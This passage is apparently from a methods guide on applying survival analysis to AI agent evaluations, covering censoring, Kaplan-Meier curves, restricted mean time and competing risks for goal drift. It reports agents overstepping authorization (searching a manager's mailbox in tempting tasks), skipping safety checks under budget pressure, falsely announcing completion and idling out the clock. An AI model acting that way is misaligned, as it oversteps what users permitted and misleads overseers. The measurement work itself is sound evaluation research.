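The other 192 runs on WebShop, the shopping benchmark, all ended in parser failures, in which the agent's output was too malformed for the software to carry out. Raghu and colleagues do not count these runs as censored, because the agent produced the bad output itself and an agent that does so is probably also struggling with the task. They leave these runs out and analyze the remaining 308.

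A parser failure is not an administrative cut-off, but excluding the runs that had one removes 38% of all runs, so the results describe only those in which the agent's output stayed readable. In a study of drift, a parser failure would count as a breakdown.

The 145 runs that hit the budget lasted 30 steps, against about 10 for finished runs, which suggests their tasks were harder. Yet the agent's stated confidence was almost the same in both groups. Raghu and colleagues recalibrated the stated probabilities, then scored them by the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a constant forecast of 50% scores −0.69. On finished runs alone, the agent's average score was −0.816. Including the censored runs raised it to −0.657, a difference of 0.159 (95% interval 0.133 to 0.188).

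On finished runs, the agent's forecasts scored slightly better than a constant forecast equal to the overall success rate. Including the censored runs cut that lead by 21% to 34% under three ways of weighting the steps. Under a fourth, which put most weight on the first few steps, the agent's forecasts scored worse than the constant forecast.

These figures use the simple version of the score, which makes the strong assumption that every censored run would eventually fail. Raghu and colleagues tested that assumption on HotpotQA by resuming 100 runs that had hit the budget, up to ten times each. In the 87 runs with enough usable continuations, the average chance of success was 24%. About two-thirds of these runs never succeeded, but 23% succeeded more than half the time. Treating them all as failures raised the score by 0.105. Some continuations had no clear result. Counting those as failures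 made the increase 0.101, and counting them as successes made it 0.158. These bounds are narrow enough to be useful.

### Agents that know their budget

A fixed budget can also change what the agent does before the budget runs out. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes agents that are told after each step how many tokens remain and must re-plan accordingly, so what they do at step 40 is meant to depend on whether the budget ends soon.

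Two papers give reasons to think that drift could also depend on the budget. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, argue that an agent with few steps left may have to choose between failing its task and skipping safety checks. Their pilot test made runs longer instead of tightening a limit, so it does not isolate the effect of a budget. *Polished but Unresolved* (2026) identified an internal state in language models that biases agents nearing their final submission toward finishing before they have met all the task's requirements. An agent that can see its budget running out might enter that state sooner, but this has not been tested.

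The best experimental evidence so far suggests that telling an agent its budget can have little effect. Nabi and colleagues had an open-weight model repair short programs, with 544 runs per condition. It solved the problem in 73.5% of runs without an enforced cap, and in 53.5% with a cap of 1,532 tokens that the prompt did not mention. All 253 unsuccessful runs in the capped condition ended at the cap. Because the model was not told about the cap, the drop of 20 percentage points reflects work cut short and not a change in behavior. An evaluation that merges budget exhaustion with failure, as 79 of the 102 that Bouke audited do, would show only a lower success rate.

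The success rate was 57.9% when the prompt announced the cap, 4.4 points above the baseline, and 60.7% when the prompt instead included an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The difference between the announcement and this placebo was −2.8 points (95% interval −6.2 to +0.7). A running countdown did no better than a neutral message.

This rules out a large effect on success in short repair jobs, but it provides little evidence about drift in long runs, where an agent has more opportunity to change its plans. The type of budget may also matter. Agents are poor at predicting their own token use, according to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), but they can count steps exactly. Nabi and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with limits on the number of interactions.

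If an agent does respond to its budget, the estimates are valid only for that budget. Suppose the drift hazard is 0.01 per step until the last ten steps of a known budget, when it jumps to 0.05. With a budget of 50 steps, S(50) is 0.99^40 × 0.95^10, or 40%. With a budget of 200, the hazard is still 0.01 at step 50, so S(50) is 61%. Extrapolating from the 50-step result alone would give an S(200) of 0.40^4, or 3%, but the true figure with a budget of 200 is 9%.

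Bouke therefore recommends that evaluations state whether the agent knew its budget. Running the same agent with two budgets and comparing the survival curves over the steps they share directly tests whether the agent responds to the budget. If it does not, the curves should differ only by chance. The prompts should differ only in the stated budget, since Nabi and colleagues found that even an irrelevant sentence can change the results.

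Budgets set in hours can add a further complication. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can control how long they work, separately records cases in which an agent sleeps until its time is up. On a wall-clock scale, those idle hours would count as hours without drift.

### Predicting how long a run will take

Evaluators can also use censored runs to forecast the next task. Lotan and colleagues want to give a user, before a run starts, an upper bound on how many interactions the agent will need to succeed. The bound should hold for 90% of tasks on average, and the evaluator can run only a limited number of interactions per task.

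Lotan and colleagues start from a standard way of correcting forecasts as results come in, which widens later bounds whenever a run exceeds its bound and narrows them slightly whenever a run finishes in time. A run stopped before its bound may not show whether the bound was right, so they decide at random whether to follow each run as far as its bound or not to run it at all. If the chance of following a run is 25%, each run that is observed to exceed its bound counts as four.

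Those weights are correct on average but make the corrections erratic, because most tasks give no signal and an occasional one gives a very large signal. The method, called PROBE, fills the gaps with a model's estimate of the chance that the bound fails. Let ρ be that estimate, π the probability of following the run, and I a marker that is 1 if the run is followed and 0 if not. PROBE adds

ρ × (1 − I/π)

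to the weighted error. With ρ = 0.1 and π = 0.25, an unobserved run counts as 0.1 of a miss, an observed success within the bound counts as −0.3, and an observed miss counts as 3.7. The added term averages zero because I equals 1 with probability π. A poor model therefore makes the corrections noisier but does not bias them.

Lotan and colleagues tested PROBE on records of agents fixing software, with an average budget of 15 interactions per task and a target of 90%:

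| Method | Share of runs within the bound | Average bound |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected forecasts | 82% | 80 |
| Weighting alone | 97% | 258 |
| PROBE | 89% | 113 |

The uncorrected forecasts were too optimistic, and weighting alone gave bounds too wide to be of much use. The bounds were wide partly because an extra rule counted every skipped run as a miss. Without that rule, weighting alone covered only 84% of runs, with an average bound of 85.

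The software test is weaker evidence about time to success than the table suggests. It measures time as the number of entries in the agent's log, whether or not the agent fixed the problem, and Lotan and colleagues removed runs with more than 300 entries. The test therefore shows that PROBE can predict the length of a run from incomplete observations. Predicting time to success is harder because some runs never succeed. If more than 10% of tasks have such runs, no finite bound on time to success can hold for 90% of tasks.

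Lotan and colleagues note that the same approach could cover unwanted events such as policy violations. For drift, an operator would instead need a lower bound, which is a number of steps that 90% of runs complete before they leave their goal. The guarantee would apply to the stream of tasks as a whole, so runs on one kind of task could still drift much earlier than the bound if enough runs on other kinds lasted past it.

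## How are the Kaplan-Meier curve and the average time to failure calculated?

The Kaplan-Meier curve estimates the survival function from a mixture of runs that fail and runs that hit a limit first. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the method in 1958, and it requires no assumption about how the hazard changes during a run. For now, count both drift and breakdown as failures, so that S(t) is the probability that an agent has got through step t while still working toward its goal. (Splitting the curve by type of failure takes other methods.)

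Let n(u) be the number of runs in the risk set at step u, and d(u) the number that fail at that step. The estimated hazard is d(u)/n(u), which goes into the product formula for S(t) given earlier:

S(t) = (1 − d(1)/n(1)) × (1 − d(2)/n(2)) × … × (1 − d(t)/n(t)).

A step without a failure contributes a factor of 1, so the curve stays level there.

### The curve for the ten runs

Only seven of the 100 steps in the fund manager example have a failure, which makes the calculation short:

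| Step | Run | Ending | Runs at risk | Factor | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | Breakdown | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 20 | B | Drift | 9 | 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 30 | C | Breakdown | 8 | 7/8 | 0.70 |
| 40 | D | Drift | 7 | 6/7 | 0.60 |
| 50 | E | Cut-off | 6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 60 | F | Drift | 5 | 4/5 | 0.48 |
| 70 | G | Breakdown | 4 | 3/4 | 0.36 |
| 80 | H | Drift | 3 | 2/3 | 0.24 |
| 100 | I, J | Cut-off | 2 | 1 | 0.24 |

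Up to step 40, each failure lowers the curve by a tenth, because no run has been censored yet. Run E completed step 50, so it is still in the risk set at that step, but it leaves afterwards. Its departure does not lower the curve, but it makes later drops larger. In effect, run E's tenth is divided equally among the five remaining runs, F to J, so the next three failures lower the curve by 0.12 each instead of 0.1.

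The estimate of S(100) is 24%. Leaving out run E would give 2/9, or 22%. Counting it as a failure at step 50 would give 20%, and counting it as a run that never fails would give 30%. The constant-hazard method estimates a hazard of 0.0125 per step from seven failures in 560 observed steps, so its estimate of S(100) is 0.9875 to the power 100, or 28%.

Like that method, the Kaplan-Meier curve assumes that cut-offs are uninformative. D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues (2021), in *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, add that cases entering a study early and late should have the same chances of survival. An evaluation that takes weeks could violate this assumption if the developer updates the model partway through.

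### How precise the curve is

Greenwood's formula gives the standard error of the curve, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary if someone repeated the whole evaluation with the same number of runs. The standard error of S(t) is S(t) multiplied by the square root of

d(u)/(n(u) × (n(u) − d(u))), summed over every step u up to t.

For the ten runs at step 100, the sum is

1/90 + 1/72 + 1/56 + 1/42 + 1/20 + 1/12 + 1/6 = 0.367,

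so the standard error is 0.24 × √0.367, or about 0.15. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which here means from −0.04 to 0.52. Since a probability cannot be negative, statisticians often calculate the interval for log(−log S) and convert it back. That gives 0.04 to 0.54. Ten runs therefore cannot distinguish an agent that almost always fails within 100 steps from one that gets through more than half the time. A hundred runs with the same pattern of endings would have a standard error of about 0.05.

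The last term, 1/6, makes up almost half of the sum, although it comes from a single failure. Only three runs were left at step 80, so the hazard there is very uncertain. The right-hand end of a Kaplan-Meier curve is often unreliable for this reason. If run I had hit its token cap at step 85, run J would have been the only run left at risk. If run J had then drifted at step 95, the curve would have dropped from 0.24 to zero, even though runs E and I were still on their goal when last observed.

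To let readers judge this, a plot should show the number of runs at risk underneath the curve. For the ten runs, the numbers just before steps 1, 21, 41, 61 and 81 are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* (Zabor, Pennell and Patil, 2026) suggests ending the plot where fewer than about five cases remain at risk in any group. The curve for the ten runs would then end soon after step 60, without its last two drops. *Which test for crossing survival curves?* (Dormuth, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed cancer trials and found that 28% of those with published survival curves omitted the numbers at risk.

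### When fewer than half the runs fail

The median time to failure is the first step at which S(t) is 0.5 or lower. For the ten runs, that is step 60, where the curve drops from 0.6 to 0.48.

If the curve never falls to 0.5, the median is undefined. D'Arrigo and colleagues give an example from a study of 94 glaucoma patients. Among those with low antioxidant levels, the median time until the disease progressed was 12 months. Among those with high levels, fewer than half got worse during the study, so there was no median. Tests of reliable agents will often have no median either. An evaluator can then report an earlier point on the curve, such as the step by which a quarter of runs have failed (step 30 for the ten runs).

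Substituting the median among the runs that failed is a mistake. The seven failures came at steps 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 70 and 80, so their median is 40 instead of 60. This median can also fall when the agent improves. If a better agent had brought runs F, G and H to step 100 without failing, the remaining failures would have come at steps 10, 20, 30 and 40, and their median would have dropped to 25.

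The median time to failure among failed runs, like the average, depends on the budget. For the agent with a constant hazard of 0.01 per step, the true median is 69 steps, but the median among failed runs is 22 with a budget of 50 steps and 57 with a budget of 200.

Some published medians are hard to interpret. In the delayed-reward experiment described earlier, Bogdanov and colleagues report a median of 17.0 steps, although 82% of runs never took the small reward. In a related study, *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) report a median of about 14.8 steps, although 76% of the 19,200 runs held out to the end. The median over all runs is undefined in both cases because fewer than half the runs gave in. The 14.8 also can't be the median among only the runs that gave in, because more than half of those gave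 in at the first opportunity (12.5% of all runs, out of the 24.1% that ever gave in).

In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) simulated 847 multi-agent workflows and scored their stability on an index where 1 means perfectly stable. Drift counted as detectable when the index was below 0.85, which happened after a median of 73 interactions, with the middle half of cases between 52 and 114. The same question arises here, because Rath does not state whether the median covers all workflows or only those that drifted.

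The median seems to cover only the workflows that drifted. Rath writes that tests of fewer than 50 turns catch only 25% of eventual drift cases, which nearly matches the lower quartile of 52. Under a stricter definition (an index below 0.70 for more than 100 interactions), 342 workflows drifted, or 40% of the total, so the median time to that event across all workflows would be undefined.

Other numbers are consistent with a median over all workflows. The index fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions early on. If it started at 0.94, the value for the untreated group in a later experiment, it would fall below 0.85 after about 56 interactions, so most workflows might have reached that point by 73 interactions.

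The quartile of 52 is puzzling under either reading of the median. The index compares windows of 50 interactions with a baseline of the first 20, so the first full window after the baseline ends at interaction 70, later than the quartile. The median of 73 seems more likely to cover only the workflows that drifted, but the figures aren't enough to confirm this. The workflows were simulated, so 73 doesn't measure how long real agents last.

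### Testing whether two curves differ

The standard way to test whether two agents have the same survival curve is the log-rank test. If their hazards were equal, failures at each step would be divided between them in proportion to the runs each still had at risk. With n₁ of the n runs at risk belonging to the first agent and d failures in total, its expected number of failures at that step is

e₁ = n₁ × d/n.

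The analyst sums the differences between observed and expected failures over all steps and divides the total by the standard deviation expected from chance alone. The variance at each step is n₁n₂d(n − d)/(n²(n − 1)), where n₂ is the number of the second agent's runs at risk. A result beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The test works best when one agent's hazard is a fixed multiple of the other's. It can fail badly when the curves cross, because early and late differences cancel out. For example, suppose agents X and Y each have 100 runs. Forty of X's runs fail at step 10, sixty of Y's fail at step 90, and the rest never fail.

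| Step | X at risk | Y at risk | Failures | Expected for X | Observed for X | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 40 | +20 |
| 90 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 22.5 | 0 | −22.5 |

The differences add up to −2.5, and this sum has a standard deviation of 4.1, so the test statistic is −0.6. The log-rank test therefore gives no evidence of a difference between an agent with 40% of its runs failing almost immediately and an agent with no failures until step 90.

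Survival curves often cross in medical studies. *Statistical Inference Methods for Two Crossing Survival Curves* cites a review of 175 survival studies, 47% of which had crossing curves. Researchers had used the log-rank test in 70% of those cases. In simulations for *Beyond Bonferroni*, an adjusted log-rank test was the most powerful of the tests compared when hazards were proportional, but its power dropped sharply when the curves crossed.

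Dormuth and colleagues applied the log-rank test and ten other tests to 18 cancer trials with crossing curves. The log-rank test found no significant differences, while the other tests found them in nine of the trials. The simulations are better evidence against the log-rank test, because 15 of the trials were selected partly for having a non-significant log-rank result, and running ten more tests raises the chance of a false positive.

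Some of the other tests combine several versions of the log-rank test that give more weight to early, middle or late failures. One of these found a difference in eight of the 18 trials. However, such tests show that two curves differ, but not by how much. An operator choosing between X and Y would also want to know how many more steps of useful work one provides.

### Restricted mean time

The restricted mean time is the average number of steps a run lasts before failing, counting no run beyond a chosen end point L. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, compare it to a life expectancy over a limited period. It equals the area under the survival curve up to L. With discrete steps, that area is a sum:

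S(0) + S(1) + … + S(L − 1).

The ten runs have S = 1 for the first ten terms, 0.9 for the next ten, and so on. With an end point of 100 steps, the restricted mean is

10 × 1 + 10 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.48 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.24 = 59.2 steps.

The agent therefore lasts an average of 59.2 steps out of a possible 100. (A run that fails at step 10 counts as lasting ten steps.) Averaging the last step of each run would give 56, because it would treat run E as failing at step 50. The Kaplan-Meier method in effect counts run E as lasting 82 steps, the average for the five runs that outlasted it. If no run is cut off before the end point, the restricted mean equals the ordinary average.

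The restricted mean, unlike the median, can be calculated even when most runs never fail. Bogdanov and colleagues, for example, report a restricted mean of 16.47 steps out of 20.

To calculate the standard error, the analyst multiplies each term in Greenwood's sum by the square of the area under the curve between that failure and the end point, adds the results, and takes the square root. Early failures get more weight because they lower more of the curve. For the ten runs, the area is 49.2 after the first failure and 4.8 after the last. The standard error is about 10 steps, which gives a 95% interval of 39 to 79 steps.

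### Choosing the end point

All the agents in a comparison must have the same end point, because no restricted mean can exceed it. The agent with a constant hazard of 0.01 has a restricted mean of 39.5 steps with an end point of 50, and 86.6 with an end point of 200. Dividing each mean by its end point still gives different results for the same agent, 79% and 43%. If two evaluations used budgets of 50 and 200 steps, they can be compared only up to step 50.

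Within the range that the data cover, the end point should reflect how long the agent will work in practice. Agents X and Y show how much this matters. Suppose their budget was 400 steps and there were no failures after step 90:

| End point | X lasts on average | Y lasts on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 64 | 94 |
| 250 steps | 154 | 154 |
| 400 steps | 244 | 214 |

Y is the better choice for tasks of 100 steps and X for tasks of 400. At 250 steps their restricted means are equal, although their curves are very different. Equal restricted means can therefore come from different patterns of failure, so a plot of both curves should accompany the numbers.

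The end point can decide which agent looks better, so evaluators should fix it before they see the results. Royston and Parmar instead suggest choosing the end point that gives the final analysis the most statistical power. Klinglmüller, Fellinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials*, point out that the quantity being estimated then depends on chance, and they prefer an end point fixed in advance for trials meant to confirm a result. Their advice seems right for comparing agents, since a developer free to choose afterwards could pick 100 steps to favor Y or 400 to favor X.

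Enough runs must also still be at risk at the end point for the estimate to be stable, as *Comparative effectiveness research with average hazard for censored time-to-event outcomes* notes. *Pitfall in the Design and Analysis of Comparative Oncology Trials* suggests repeating the analysis with several end points to see whether the conclusion changes.

### Reporting a difference in steps

The difference between two restricted means is the area between the two curves up to the end point, counted as negative where the second curve is higher. If the two sets of runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For X and Y at 100 steps, we could report that Y lasted 30 steps longer on average out of 100 (95% interval 21 to 39). *Pitfall in the Design and Analysis of Comparative Oncology Trials* reports a breast cancer trial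 this way. Over 120 months, average survival was 107 months with one treatment and 101 with the other, a difference of 6.0 months (0.4 to 11.6).

Small evaluations can detect only large differences. If two agents each had ten runs and a standard error of 10 steps, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 14 steps and would need to be at least about 28 steps to be significant. With 100 runs each, the threshold would be about 9 steps.

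The power of a test of restricted means also depends on when the difference arises. Royston and Parmar modeled an ovarian cancer trial in which the benefit of treatment was greatest early and then faded. With five years of recruitment and three of follow-up, a test of restricted means needed 328 patients, compared with 389 for the log-rank test. When the benefit was constant, the two tests needed almost the same number (463 and 462).

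Klinglmüller and colleagues simulated a wider range of situations, including late benefits, and found that the restricted mean had less power than weighted log-rank tests in most of them. A late benefit adds little area under the survival curve before the end point, so an evaluator who suspects that a new prompt prevents only late failures will need more runs or a later end point to show a gain in average steps.

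### Several runs of the same task

The standard errors above assume that runs are independent. But evaluators often run each task several times, and a task that causes one run to fail is likely to cause others to fail too.

In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how strong this tendency can be. They had 13 models attempt each of 648 office and computing tasks four times. Each task included a tempting shortcut that exceeded the agent's authorization. For instance, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for extra background.

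Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 57% of runs. If the runs had been independent, it would have overstepped at least once in four runs on about 97% of tasks. It did so on 66%, so the failures were concentrated in certain tasks. Among tasks where it overstepped at least once, it did so in 86% of runs on average, compared with the 59% expected under independence.

Three of the models overstepped in more than half of all runs, and this recurrence rate was between 83% and 86% for them. For the other ten it was between 44% and 77%, still higher than it would be if failures were independent. Cao and colleagues designed the tasks to be tempting, so these figures do not show how strongly failures cluster in ordinary work.

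Clustering makes an evaluation less informative than its number of runs suggests. If each task has m runs and the correlation between runs of the same task is ρ, the variance of an average is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

*ClawsBench* (2026), a test of agents that handle office software, found a correlation of 0.48 between runs of the same task in a pilot. If failure times were equally correlated, 100 runs spread over 20 tasks would give about as much information as 34 independent runs. Even unlimited repeats of those 20 tasks would give no more than about 42 independent runs would. Adding tasks is therefore usually more useful than adding repeats.

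To calculate an honest interval, the analyst can resample whole tasks, a method called the cluster bootstrap. For an evaluation with 20 tasks, each round works as follows:

1. Draw 20 tasks at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take every run of each drawn task, including those that were cut off.
3. Recalculate the Kaplan-Meier curve and the restricted mean from these runs.

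After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the restricted means forms the interval. When two agents have attempted the same tasks, each round should use the same draw for both and record the difference between their restricted means. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) pairs its comparisons this way and describes its intervals as approximate because it has only 15 tasks.

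Sometimes the bootstrap needs to resample a group other than the task. Manakina and colleagues studied agents in groups of six, and in half of the conditions the agents could see what the others had done, so one agent's decision to give in could influence the rest. They bootstrap their restricted means by resampling whole trials, which allows for this influence. The intervals around their survival curves are probably too narrow, because they come from Greenwood's formula, which treats every agent as independent.

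## How are crashes, loops and capability breakdown kept apart from drift?

The Kaplan-Meier curve for the ten runs falls to 0.24 at step 100, so an estimated 76% of runs fail by then. The curve counts both drift and breakdown as failures, so it doesn't show how many of those runs drifted. To estimate that, an analyst has to classify how each run ended and then use an estimator that treats each type of ending separately. Breakdown is a competing event, because an agent that has crashed or got stuck in a loop can no longer drift.

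### Classifying the endings

The analyst reads each run from the start and records the first event that ends its time at risk. Later events do not change the record.

| What happened first | Type of ending | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent met the stated definition of drift | Drift | Event of interest |
| The agent crashed its own program, looped or could no longer act coherently | Breakdown | Competing event |
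| The agent finished the task | Completion | Competing event |
| The agent declared the task impossible or handed it to a person | Safe stop | Competing event |
| The run reached its step or token budget | Cut-off | Censored |
| A server or network failed for reasons unrelated to the agent | Infrastructure fault | Censored |

The end of a run is usually censoring if the agent could have continued the task had the evaluator let it, and a competing event if it could not. A run that stops at a 100-step budget is censored, because the agent would have continued with a larger budget. Finishing the task at step 30 is a competing event, because the agent can no longer drift on that task.

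An infrastructure fault, such as a dropped network connection, usually has nothing to do with the agent's behavior, so the analyst can censor the run at its last good step. Evaluators often rerun the interrupted cases instead. UK AISI's *Errors and Limits*, part of the manual for the evaluation software Inspect, describes how to retry a failed evaluation while keeping the samples that had already finished. Rerunning is convenient, but it favors short runs because a long run has more chances to hit a fault. Suppose half of an agent's runs drift at step 10 and half at step 90, and the server has a 1% chance of failing at each step. If the evaluator repeats every interrupted run until it ends without a fault, about 69% of the final records will show drift at step 10. Treating the interrupted runs as censored gives the correct estimate of 50%.

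Some faults also depend on the agent. An agent that starts many heavy processes is more likely to exhaust the machine's memory, and a slow one is more likely to hit a time limit. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, addressed this in version 4.0 with recalibrated memory and processors and an eight-hour limit for every task. Frontier models now rarely or never time out, and the remaining errors are largely refusals and replies that exceed the output limit. Sonnet 5, which still timed out sometimes, used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. Providing generous resources is better than trying to work out afterwards whether the agent caused each crash. It can also change the results noticeably. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points between the most and least generous settings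 on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench.

A crash in the software that carries out the model's actions is a breakdown, even if the model did nothing wrong, because that software is part of the agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also treats it as part of the agent. A crash in the separate software that runs and grades the test is an infrastructure fault.

### Hard cases

A run that drifts and then loops counts as drift. If run B had started buying for profit at step 20 and fallen into an endless loop at step 35, its record would still be drift at step 20.

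It is less clear how to classify a loop of off-goal actions. Suppose the fund manager keeps submitting the same order for a high-emission stock, whatever reply it gets. Every order goes against the goal, but the agent is no longer pursuing profit or anything else. One workable rule is to count off-goal actions as drift only while the agent still responds to new information. The test for loops must then need no more steps than the test for drift. If drift is recorded after two off-goal steps and a loop after three identical ones, every loop of this kind will be recorded as drift.

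Malformed output is a breakdown if it ends the run, as it did in the shopping runs with parser failures. If the software asks the agent to try again and the agent recovers, the run continues. A run that ends because a reply exceeds the output limit is closer to a breakdown than to a budget cut-off. Although the evaluator fixed that limit in advance, a well-functioning agent can stay within it.

It can be impossible to tell from a summary whether a tool error means that the agent misused a working tool or correctly used a broken one. Of the 278 customer-service runs that Raghu and colleagues had, 70 stopped on a tool error and six because the simulated environment shut down. Since the tool errors leave a quarter of all runs in doubt, an analyst should estimate the results twice, once counting these errors as agent failures and once as tool failures.

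Agents also sometimes announce that a run has ended when it hasn't. Bouke puts unverified claims of completion in a separate category, and counts an attempt to stop as a safe stop only if the software carries it out. In *HopRefusalBench*, which Bouke cites, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that further searching led agents to reverse between 20% and 67% of initially correct refusals. If the software lets the agent continue after a refusal, the run should stay in the risk set.

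### Cause-specific hazard and cumulative incidence

Let T now be the step of a run's first event of any type. The cause-specific hazard of drift is the probability of drifting at step t among runs that have had no event before it:

h_drift(t) = Pr(T = t and the event is drift | T ≥ t).

The hazard of breakdown has the same form. *Competing risks and the clinical community* describes such hazards as forces that draw a patient from the starting state into one of the possible endings. A run can have only one first event, so the hazards of the different event types add up to the total hazard h(t).

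The cumulative incidence of drift is the probability that a run has drifted by step t, with all the competing events in play:

F_drift(t) = Pr(T ≤ t and the event is drift).

To drift at step u, a run must get through the first u − 1 steps without any event and then drift. Adding up these probabilities gives

F_drift(t) = S(0) × h_drift(1) + S(1) × h_drift(2) + … + S(t − 1) × h_drift(t),

where S is the probability of having had no event of any type.

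The hazard alone determines the curve only when there is a single type of event. With several types, S also depends on the competing hazards. *A Reproducible and Extensible Framework for Benchmarking Competing Risks Survival Models* (Sierra, McLean and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cancer therapy that increases the risk of cardiovascular death but has no effect on the hazard of dying from cancer. Fewer patients on the therapy would die of cancer because more of them would die of heart disease first.

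Making an agent more robust can increase the share of runs that drift, even if its tendency to drift stays the same. Suppose the hazards per step are 0.01 for drift and 0.03 for breakdown. About 25% of runs then drift within 100 steps. If a software update cuts the breakdown hazard to 0.01 without changing the drift hazard, 43% will drift, because more runs last long enough to do so. Someone who saw only the cumulative incidences might conclude that the update had made the agent more prone to drift. The cumulative incidence is useful for predicting how many runs will drift, but a developer checking whether the agent's tendency to drift has changed should look at the cause-specific hazard.

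### The Aalen-Johansen estimate for the ten runs

Odd Aalen and Søren Johansen published the standard estimator of cumulative incidence in 1978. It replaces each hazard in the sum with the observed proportion, so a step with d_drift(u) drifts among n(u) runs at risk adds

S(u − 1) × d_drift(u)/n(u)

to the estimate for drift. S comes from the Kaplan-Meier curve for all failures together, which the previous section calculated.

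| Step | Run | Ending | S just before | Runs at risk | Amount added | Drift so far | Breakdown so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | Breakdown | 1.00 | 10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 20 | B | Drift | 0.90 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 30 | C | Breakdown | 0.80 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 40 | D | Drift | 0.70 | 7 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 60 | F | Drift | 0.60 | 5 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 70 | G | Breakdown | 0.48 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
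| 80 | H | Drift | 0.36 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

By step 100, an estimated 44% of runs have drifted, 32% have broken down and 24% are still working toward their goal. These shares add up to 100%. Subtracting the drift estimate from 100% gives 56%, the probability of not having drifted, which includes the runs that broke down. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* warns against reading this figure as the probability of having had no event.

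The 44% estimate is rough because it comes from only ten runs, and its standard error is about 17 percentage points. Bouke recommends bootstrap intervals for estimates like this.

The estimates also depend on how a run's ending is classified. Run A ended when "the program crashed". If a faulty server caused the crash, A is censored at step 10 and its one-tenth weight is split equally among the other nine runs. The estimate for drift then rises to 49% and the estimate for breakdown falls to 24%.

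### Other answers from the same runs

Handling the cut-offs or breakdowns differently gives quite different figures for drift by step 100:

| Treatment | Drift by step 100 |
|---|---|
| Count cut-off runs as never drifting | 0.40 |
| Treat breakdowns as competing events | 0.44 |
| Treat breakdowns as cut-offs | 0.59 |
| Leave out the runs that broke down | 0.64 |
| Count breakdowns as drift | 0.76 |

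The lowest figure is the plain share, four drifts in ten runs. It assumes that run E, which its token cap stopped at step 50, would not have drifted later. The Aalen-Johansen estimate instead divides E's weight of one tenth equally among runs F to J, as the Kaplan-Meier curve did. Two of these five runs later drifted, which adds 0.1 × 2/5 = 0.04. The gap is small because only one run hit a limit early, but it would grow if more did.

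The figure of 0.59 comes from a Kaplan-Meier curve for drift alone, with runs A, C and G leaving the risk set as if a budget had stopped them:

1 − 8/9 × 6/7 × 4/5 × 2/3 = 0.59.

This method passes the weight of each run that leaves to the runs that remain. That is reasonable for run E, which would have kept working, but a crashed agent has no later steps in which to drift. Run H counts for 0.20 of the total instead of 0.12. Medical registries have the same problem with hip replacements, since a patient who has died cannot need a second operation. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* points out that treating these deaths as censored exaggerates the risk of a second operation.

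If an analyst estimates breakdown the same way, treating drifts as cut-offs, the result is 0.41. The estimates for drift and breakdown then add up to slightly more than 1, when they should total less than 1 because runs I and J reached step 100 without either event. The drift estimate of 0.59 could still be valid as an estimate of how often the agent would drift if it never broke down, but only if breakdown and drift are independent, an assumption that *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls untestable.

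Runs A, C and G stayed on their goal for 10, 30 and 70 steps before they broke down. Leaving them out gives 0.64 because it discards those 110 steps without drift. The result describes only runs that never break down, and an operator cannot tell at launch whether a run will be one of them.

The highest figure, 0.76, correctly estimates the share of runs that fail in any way. Calling it a drift rate is a mistake for anyone choosing a remedy, because a clearer statement of the agent's goal might prevent drift but probably won't stop a program from crashing.

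Of the five figures, only 0.40 and 0.44 are so close that, with ten runs, the choice between them hardly matters. The other gaps do not shrink with more data, because a thousand runs with the same proportions of endings at the same steps would give the same five figures.

The choice of method hardly matters when breakdowns are rare. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* recommends a competing-risks analysis when competing events affect more than 10% of cases or are at least as numerous as the events of interest. By that standard, the two parser failures in Raghu and colleagues' 2,290 StrategyQA runs are negligible, but the 192 in 500 shopping runs call for a competing-risks analysis.

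### Steps lost to each kind of failure

The cumulative incidences also divide up the lost working time. The restricted mean for the ten runs was 59.2 steps out of 100, so the average run lost 40.8 steps to failure. A failure at step 20 loses 80 steps, and the analyst multiplies each loss by the amount that the failure added to the cumulative incidence:

- **Drift:** 80 × 0.10 + 60 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.12 + 20 × 0.12 = 21.2 steps.
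- **Breakdown:** 90 × 0.10 + 70 × 0.10 + 30 × 0.12 = 19.6 steps.

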